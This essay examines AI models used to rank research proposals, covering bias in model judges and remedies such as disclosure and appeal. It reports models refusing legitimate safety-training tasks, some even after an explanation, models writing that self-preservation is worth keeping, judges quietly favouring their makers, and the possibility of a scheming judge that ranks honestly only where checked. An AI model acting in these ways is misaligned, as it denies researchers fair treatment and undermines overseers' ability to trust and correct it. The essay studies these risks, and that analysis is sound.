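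How much these preferences affect a ranking depends on who wrote the proposals. If one model wrote them all, its preference for its own style doesn't favor any particular proposal. Self-preference is a greater danger when models vote on one another's ideas, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' ranking, where 100 of the 600 questions shown to each model were its own. Mixing judges from several developers would reduce that effect, but not the judges' shared preference for AI prose, which puts researchers who write their own proposals at a disadvantage.

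*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when recommending options in several domains. That could matter to a funder choosing between fields, such as AI research and hearing loss, but hardly at all within alignment science, where every proposal concerns AI.

### A lean toward the maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models judge the companies that built them more leniently than other companies. They preregistered their method, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. On the resulting scale, 0 means that a company's models treat its scandals like other companies' scandals, and 1 means that they always excuse their own company and always condemn the others.

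xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, all clearly above zero. Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's did not differ from zero. The effects are small enough that a user would never notice them in a single conversation. But a prioritizer that scores a study of, say, chatbots and self-harm has to judge how serious the existing reports are, and it would apply the same small discount to every such study about its maker.

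The models that acted as judges favoured no company's models, probably because nobody told them which company's model had written each answer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could see a name. Coding agents were given a file with four answers to each question, all from the same model but labelled as coming from four different ones. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the answer labelled as an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. In a tournament, that ratio would equal a gap of about 61 Elo points. OpenAI's Codex treated the two labels equally on the proofs but favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions. None of the agents' reports mentioned the labels. Telling the agents to read only the questions and answers removed the effect in both.

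Another of their tests is closer to a research tool. A user deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one asks which papers are relevant. According to one well-known paper, employees can reshape dull jobs, which favours taking the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. A prioritizer that gathered its background reading this way could skew the candidate pool before scoring anything.

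Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank AI companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude. GPT models did not favor OpenAI on the job question, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

Neither study explains where the lean comes from. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train it in deliberately or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. A model might also develop the goal of protecting its maker's reputation by itself. Only that last goal would be the model's own preference. If the company put the lean there, the ranking would serve the model's owner. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would test whether models give lower ranks to research proposals that could embarrass their makers.

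### Research that would change the model

The evidence on whether models act on preferences about their own training comes mainly from one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. Some tasks had ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics. Others aimed to make a model less likely to preserve itself or report people to the authorities, or to change its values. The work included writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitoring tools. In some versions the assistant was doing research on itself, and in others on a different model.

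The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged some cases, but people who checked a sample judged every case in it to be a false alarm. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the safety tasks. The older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

Some refusals look like a preference about how AI should be. The models sometimes wrote that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping. In other refusals, they wrote that an AI shouldn't help train itself without proper human approval, or that a task was too broad for them to carry out alone, which sounds more like caution. Refusals were also about as common when the research concerned a different model, which counts against self-interest as the explanation. However, a model could still protect a trait it favours in other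 models.

Sonnet 4.5 refused to help Souly and colleagues format text that described their own test scenarios. In another project, it refused to edit transcripts until a researcher explained why the work mattered, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

This is weak evidence about rankings. The researchers picked aims that had provoked odd behaviour in earlier versions, so the refusals are little evidence about ordinary research, and the models could often tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Anthropic has since released several newer models. More importantly, declining to do research is different from ranking it low. A user who is refused can ask somebody else, but if a judge gave the same project a 4 instead of a 6, there would be no sign that anything had happened.

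### Research that people can't easily check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why a hidden bias would matter more for some kinds of research than others. He writes about AI that does alignment research, but the argument also applies to AI that ranks it.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new, testable predictions, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, experiments and proofs don't settle much, and people mostly have to judge ideas by thinking about them. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of agreement and progress much weaker there. He believes that a lot of alignment research is normal science, which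 he is fairly optimistic about automating, but that some is conceptual.

Deciding which alignment problems deserve work is largely conceptual too, and Bowkis and colleagues also count it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. If a judge leans toward a method meant to raise a benchmark score and the method fails, the funder finds out within weeks. But when the judge leans against a study of how future models might hide their aims, nobody does the study, so no result can show that the ranking was wrong.

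People can also evaluate the judge instead of its rankings, by testing it on questions with known answers or examining its internal workings, and then decide how far to trust it elsewhere. This works only if its behaviour carries over, and even an honest judge's accuracy may not carry over well. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster, but its forecasts explained 94% of the variation in results on one task and 39% on another.

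The problem is worse if the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the people it serves. Carlsmith notes that a scheming model might deliberately do worse in some fields than in others, or withhold good research it could have done. A scheming prioritizer could rank honestly wherever people check and skew the rest. Carlsmith therefore wants stricter evaluation if scheming is possible. He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else, including methods for detecting scheming. For a prioritizer, that would mean trusting it early with experiments that finish in weeks and much later with choosing between whole research agendas.

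### Telling an error from a preference

One explanation is that all these leanings are training errors that better data will remove, and it has a good deal of support. In Finke and Casper's study, the newest model from each of the four companies whose models showed partiality was the least partial. A plain instruction corrected the grading by label. In *TASTE*, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' verdicts, which is hard to explain as a preference.

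The reply is probably right about most of the habits, but it is too optimistic about fixing them. Developers already use AI judges to train other models, as Tong and colleagues did, so one judge's preferences can enter the next generation's training data. Finke and Casper also suggest that newer models may appear less biased because they more often recognise when they are being tested. And a researcher who loses a grant to a more polished proposal is harmed just as much if the judge's bias was accidental.

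Some changes to a test should affect an error differently from a preference.

| What researchers change | Probable result if the lean is an error | Probable result if it is a preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wording of the instructions | The lean shrinks, vanishes or reverses | It stays |
| The writing style of the same proposal | Scores follow the style | Scores follow the project |
| The version of the model | The lean comes and goes | It lasts until someone trains against it |
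| The maker of the model | Models trained on similar text share the lean | Each model favours its own maker or its own future |
| The judge's access to company names | The lean disappears | It returns elsewhere, for example as a low score for feasibility |

No single row is decisive. The taste for AI prose appears in models from different makers and is almost certainly a habit, and a company could deliberately train a bias into several versions of its model. The most informative sign is whether the scores change with a project's consequences when everything else stays the same.

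Researchers could test whether a model judges proposals differently when they would change the model itself. They would write 200 alignment proposals in three versions, differing only in whether the project would change the judge's own model, a rival's model or an unnamed one. Judges from four makers would score them all, with several wordings of the instructions. If Claude gave a lower score to a project to make Claude easier to switch off than to the same project for Gemini, and Gemini did the reverse, bad data would be an unlikely explanation. If the scores barely differed between versions, that would be good evidence against such a preference, at least in models that can't recognise the test.

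## Would disclosure and a right to object correct a skewed ranking?

Discovering that an AI judge is biased doesn't by itself help the people whose projects it marked down. The obvious remedy combines disclosure, so that they find out what happened, with contestability, so that they can challenge the decision and have someone with authority reconsider it.

Health insurers faced a similar problem long before AI. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin looked at how American insurers chose which treatments to cover. Patients, doctors and insurers disagreed about the moral principles behind those choices. Daniels and Sabin didn't expect agreement, so they proposed four conditions for a fair procedure:

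- Publicity: the organisation publishes its decisions and its reasons.
- Relevance: fair-minded people who want to cooperate would accept that those reasons bear on the choice.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure, through the organisation's own rules or the law, that it meets the other three.

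The dispute over present and catastrophic harms is similar, since the two camps are unlikely to agree on how much weight to give each but might accept a procedure for deciding. Disclosure makes the reasons for a ranking public and lets outsiders check whether they are relevant. Appeal and enforcement are harder to get, and without them a group can know why it lost and still be unable to change the result.

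### What developers would have to disclose

King wants AI-run science to come with complete provenance, a record of where each result came from. A useful record for a research ranking would have eight parts.

| Item | What to publish | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction target | The quantity the system predicts and why the developers chose it | Whether "important" means more than "likely to attract citations" |
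| Candidate pool | The sources, search terms and dates, and a list of the candidates | Whether a problem ever had a chance to rank |
| Rejected candidates | How many each filter removed, on which topics and for what reason | Whether a topic vanished before anyone scored it |
| Raters | Their backgrounds and instructions, and how many judgments each supplied | Whether one or two people decided most of the results |
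| Weights | The numbers, and the ranges within which the top places stay the same | Whether a small change reverses the order, as it did for proposals X, Y and Z |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and the spread between repeated runs | Whether a change in rank is more than noise |
| Funders | Who paid for the system, the raters and the proposals | Whether judgments that look independent come from the same source |
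| Human overrides | Each change that people made to the ranking, with a name and a reason | Whether the final list followed the ranking |

The pool and the filters deserve the most attention, because nobody can object to the low rank of a project that was never ranked. The Unjournal's dashboard handles the pool fairly well. It lists where the team found each paper separately from where the paper appeared, and visitors can suggest missing papers. Filtering is harder. According to david_reinstein, every paper gets a standard scoring pass, and only the more promising ones get a deeper analysis. A paper misjudged in the first pass may never get that analysis, so outsiders need to be able to browse the low-scoring papers too.

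Funders are on the list because they can influence which papers enter a pool without changing how papers are ranked. The dashboard takes some of its papers from "living" literature reviews, which experts keep up to date and Coefficient Giving sponsors. A scan of 11 such reviews found 85 potentially relevant papers. The sponsorship is helpful, but it also gives papers on the topics Coefficient chose to review an extra way into the pool.

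Developers who use a tournament have no weights to publish. They could publish every comparison instead, along with separate scores for novelty, feasibility and so on, so that outsiders could estimate how much each criterion counted.

### What a person who objects would need

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should let individuals contest decisions made with AI. They classify such procedures by whether they use precise rules or loose standards, and by whether they offer only a process or also a right to a particular outcome. American credit card law, for example, uses precise rules. A customer generally has 60 days to dispute a billing error, and the card company has at most 90 days to resolve it. A right to object to a research ranking would have to be mainly about process, since nobody has a right to see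 a particular project funded. Precise rules would make that right harder for an organisation to ignore.

The right to object should extend beyond rejected applicants, because the people with most at stake may never have applied. Someone who lost her savings to an AI-assisted fraud doesn't write research proposals and probably doesn't know that a ranking exists. Organisations that represent affected people should therefore be able to object even if they submitted no proposal. Researchers at a November 2025 meeting of public science agencies made a related point about AI in general. They called it unrealistic to expect each researcher, clinician or citizen to manage the risks of complex systems alone, according to the *2025 Research 7+ Meeting Report* from NSERC, Canada's main public funder of natural science and engineering.

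The grounds for objecting should be narrow enough for a panel to decide. Reasonable grounds would be that the pool left out a problem within the system's stated scope, a rater or model misread a proposal, somebody failed to declare an interest, or the organisation departed from its published criteria. Disliking the result shouldn't count. A complaint that the weights are wrong is legitimate, but it should go to whoever set them, because a panel of three has no better claim than the developers to settle that moral question.

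A human panel whose members neither built the system nor supplied its ratings should hear the objection. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI system's developers can answer for it, but the system itself can't be sanctioned and has no reputation at stake in its claims. However, experts at the 2025 meeting warned that keeping a human "in the loop" can create a false sense of security, because people find it much harder to monitor a machine than designers often assume. Panel members should therefore judge a disputed proposal before they see its score.

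The timing of an objection matters as much as its grounds. If the organisation announces the ranking and signs the grants on the same day, an objection can only affect the next year's grants. Allowing thirty days for objections and another thirty for the answer would delay most research very little. If an objection succeeded, the organisation would correct the mistake, run the prioritizer again, publish both rankings, and provide some money that it hadn't yet committed.

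### What the law requires now

A company that ranks research projects for its own staff has almost no legal duty to explain the ranking to outsiders or to hear their objections. EU law comes closest to imposing such a duty, but only if the system ranks people.

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research, according to the current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The Act doesn't apply to systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to research on an AI system before its developers put it into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The second exclusion ends once a company starts to use its prioritizer. The first may not cover research prioritizers, although it looks as though it was written for them.

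*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reads the first exclusion narrowly, stressing that research must be the only purpose. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't qualify. Pistillo leaves open whether a specialized ranking tool built by a company on top of such a model could qualify. Pistillo works at Apollo Research and wrote the memo for a Cambridge commentary on EU AI law, and it had not yet gone through review.

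It's also unclear whether ranking alignment projects inside an AI company counts as scientific research, which the Act's introductory text distinguishes from product-oriented research. Pistillo suggests using EU chemicals law as a guide, where work to develop a product or improve its production counts as product-oriented. A ranking that decided how to train the next commercial model would then probably fall outside the exclusion for scientific research, so the Act could apply. But scientific research is a broad category in EU data protection law and includes applied and privately funded work, so the company might be exempt by that standard.

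A company can't avoid the Act by keeping the tool in-house, because putting a system into service includes a developer's own use of it in the EU. An American company could also come under the Act if its Paris office acted on the ranking. But a separate passage exempts companies from the duties on general-purpose models when they use their own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for such models also agreed to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Regulators might learn from these descriptions that a model ranks safety projects, but the descriptions wouldn't give anyone a way to object.

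These uncertainties matter less than they seem to, because the right to an explanation depends on a list of high-risk uses. The list, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. No entry mentions research funding or the ranking of research.

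The nearest examples concern people, not projects. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* treats a system that decides who is eligible for a scholarship, based on income, expenses and family size, as high-risk. The Commission's *Essential Services* guidance does the same for a system that ranks applicants for social housing, because the order affects who gets a home. EU regulators therefore already accept that a ranking can do serious harm when there isn't enough for everyone. But *Essential Services* excludes a system that assesses companies' claims for costs from the high-risk category, and a university's grant application looks more like such a claim.

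A prioritizer that ranked researchers would be different, because the list includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A laboratory that scored projects partly on who would carry them out could come close to this. A system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment can avoid the high-risk label, but not if it profiles people.

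The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. Research funding would have to fit under one of them, perhaps education or employment. The rules for listed uses don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal site. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Even then, the remedy would be modest. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person has a right to an explanation if a decision about her is based on a listed system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but the article gives her no right to a different decision. A teenager whom a chatbot harmed isn't the subject of a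 company's decision to study something else, so she couldn't use this right. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would be an improvement, but only for people who have the right.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the main cases where it allows such decisions, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the result. AlgoSoc notes that the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. A ranking of projects that managers then discuss is neither fully automated nor about a person. The closest case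 would be a filter like Project Tailwind's, which rejects some submissions before any human reads them. If the GDPR applied to such a funder, an individual applicant would still have to show that losing the chance of a grant was significant enough.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo quotes, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It might apply to a prioritizer that secretly steered a company away from research on controlling AI, if that added to the risk of a catastrophe. It would not help a group that thinks the company ranks research on fraud too low.

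Public research funders could go further, because they can attach conditions to their money. Some already restrict AI use. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to keep the applications confidential. That rule covers individual reviewers and includes no guidance for applicants if a funder ranks applications by machine. At the 2025 meeting, agencies including the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation planned joint principles on disclosure and documentation, with guidance on AI in peer review and research management to follow within a year. The leaders thought the principles should become enforceable expectations in public funding. But the report describes the plan as aspirational and non-binding, and it doesn't represent the agencies' official positions.

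### An invented appeal

Suppose a foundation uses a prioritizer to rank 60 proposals about harm from AI and will give $1 million to each of the top six. Raters score each proposal out of ten on catastrophic risk and on present harm, and the foundation gives catastrophic risk a weight of 0.7. It publishes all eight items and waits 30 days before it signs any grants.

An association of people defrauded by criminals who cloned their relatives' voices reads the list and finds nothing about voice cloning among the 60 proposals. In the log of rejected candidates, the association finds two such proposals. The first filter removed them because its instructions specified work on "advanced AI systems", and voice cloning runs on small, cheap models. The association objects that the foundation's published scope is harm from AI, with no mention of advanced systems.

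A panel of three outsiders agrees. It puts the two proposals back, bringing the pool to 62, and orders new runs that change one thing at a time. First it repeats the original ranking five times, unchanged. Proposals in the middle of the list move by up to four places between runs, so the panel decides to ignore any change smaller than that.

It then compares the stronger of the two proposals, a tool that warns people when a caller's voice is artificial, with the sixth-ranked project, the last in line for funding. That project studies how models hide their aims. The original raters give the tool 2 for catastrophic risk and 6 for present harm. A new group, which includes fraud investigators and bank security staff, gives it 3 and 9. Both groups give the project on hidden aims 7 and 3.

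| Run | Weight on catastrophic risk | Voice tool's score | Hidden-aims project's score | Voice tool's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ranking | 0.7 | Not in the pool | 5.8 | None |
| Corrected pool, original raters | 0.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 44th of 62 |
| Corrected pool, new raters | 0.7 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 15th of 62 |
| Corrected pool, new raters, new weight | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4th of 62 |

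The panel publishes the table. Correcting the pool gives the tool a rank, and the new raters move it up 29 places, far more than the noise. But it still doesn't get funded at the foundation's weight. It would beat the project on hidden aims only at weights below 0.375 with the original raters, or below 0.60 with the new ones. Because the weight is a moral choice, the panel sends the question to the foundation's board. The team behind the hidden-aims project could now lose $1 million, so it gets a chance to reply.

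Suppose the board keeps 0.7, explaining that banks and phone companies have good reason to pay for fraud tools, whereas nobody else will pay for research on hidden aims. The association has lost, but it can now challenge a factual claim. If it shows next year that banks refuse to pay, the board will have to change its weight or find a better reason. The foundation also rewrites the filter's instructions so that the next proposal on cloned voices won't be filtered out in the same way.

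The appeal therefore fully corrects the mistake in the pool, partly corrects the choice of raters, and leaves the weight unchanged. This is probably realistic, because a right to object is much better at finding omissions than at changing the priorities of the people in charge.

### Gaming, secrecy, cost and power

Anyone who knows the judge's model, instructions and weights can run the judge themselves and rewrite a proposal until its score goes up. Polishing alone raised the scores of human-written papers in the simulated conference run by Li and colleagues. A funder could publish its criteria and weights before the deadline but withhold the model version and exact instructions until it has decided. It could also have a different model rewrite every proposal in the same plain format. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, since people who trained alongside the raters already have a good idea of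 what they like. Some adaptation is welcome, because the research improves when a criterion rewards a clear test of success and applicants respond by planning one.

Companies can also abuse the right to object. A company could object to a study of its own chatbot to delay it, or several companies could flood a small funder with complaints. Fixed deadlines and narrow grounds for objecting would limit the damage. So would a rule that an objection can add a project to the pool or prompt a new score, but can't delay the rest of the ranking beyond the published date.

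Disclosure is more difficult for hazardous projects. A proposal for a new way to strip the safeguards from a widely used model is useful to attackers even if nobody funds it. Applicants also have ordinary reasons for confidentiality, since a rival could take an unfunded idea and finish it first. The funder could publish the topic and reason for each decision and let only vetted reviewers read the full text. The amended AI Act has a similar compromise for enforcement cases. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, must publish the parties' names and the main content of its decisions, taking confidential information into account, and it can set the terms of disclosure when the parties disagree.

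A company could label an embarrassing project hazardous to avoid disclosing it. Publishing the share of withheld projects each year would help, because a jump from 5% to 40% would need explaining. Letting an outside reviewer choose which withheld files to inspect would also help, but the reviewer would need better access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic.

An appeal would cost a large funder relatively little. Rerunning the ranking is cheap, so most of the expense is people's time. If five new raters spent 20 minutes on each proposal, and three panel members worked for three eight-hour days, the appeal would take about 175 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, that is about $26,000, or 0.4% of the $6 million. Twenty separate appeals would use up almost 9%, so the panel should group similar objections and order one set of new runs per round. A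 funder that makes $7,000 grants couldn't afford this for each refusal, but it could hear one appeal a year about the system as a whole.

The hardest problem is that an organisation has the power to publish everything, thank the association for its comments and change nothing. This might be worse than secrecy, because the organisation can then describe its ranking as open and accountable. Daniels and Sabin's fourth condition is meant to prevent this. A funder could meet it by reserving part of its budget, say a tenth, for the appeal panel alone to spend, or by agreeing in its contract with a donor to act on the panel's findings about the pool and the raters.

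The remedy is weakest for a company's internal ranking. No current law would make the company create a panel, and its managers answer to shareholders. A government could require disclosure and appeal as a condition of public research contracts or computing power, but that would reach only companies that want them. Covering the rest would take new legislation, and legislators would have to justify giving outsiders a say in how a private company spends its research money. Their best argument is probably that some alignment research protects people who never bought the product. That supports a right to see and question the ranking more clearly than a right to overrule it.

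### Planting a skew on purpose

It is hard to measure whether appeals correct a skewed ranking, because usually nobody knows what the ranking would look like without the skew. Researchers could avoid this problem by creating the skew themselves. With the consent of a funder's board, an independent team would secretly remove ten topics from the pool before each round. Five would have the backing of an organised group, such as a patients' association or a consumer body, and five would have none. The team would put the topics back before the funder paid out any money.

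The funder would assign its rounds at random to three arrangements. In the first it would publish only the winners, in the second it would publish the full record, and in the third it would also offer an appeal to a panel with money to spend. The team would count how many of the missing topics anyone noticed, how many got back into the ranking, and how far they moved compared with the variation between repeated runs. It would also record the hours spent, the days of delay, any leak of hazardous material, and who objected. To detect gaming, reviewers who hadn't seen the AI's scores would mark a sample of proposals. If the AI's scores rose after the criteria became public and the reviewers' marks did not, applicants would have learned to raise their scores without improving their research.

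If the second arrangement recovered as many topics as the third, publicity would account for most of the correction and funders could save the expense of a panel. If outsiders noticed the missing topics in both but the funder restored them only in the third, the correction would depend on the power to spend money. Appeals might also recover four of the five topics with an organised group behind them and none of the others. The right to object would then have moved the ranking towards people who were already good at complaining, and a funder could pay somebody to search each pool for problems that have no group behind them.
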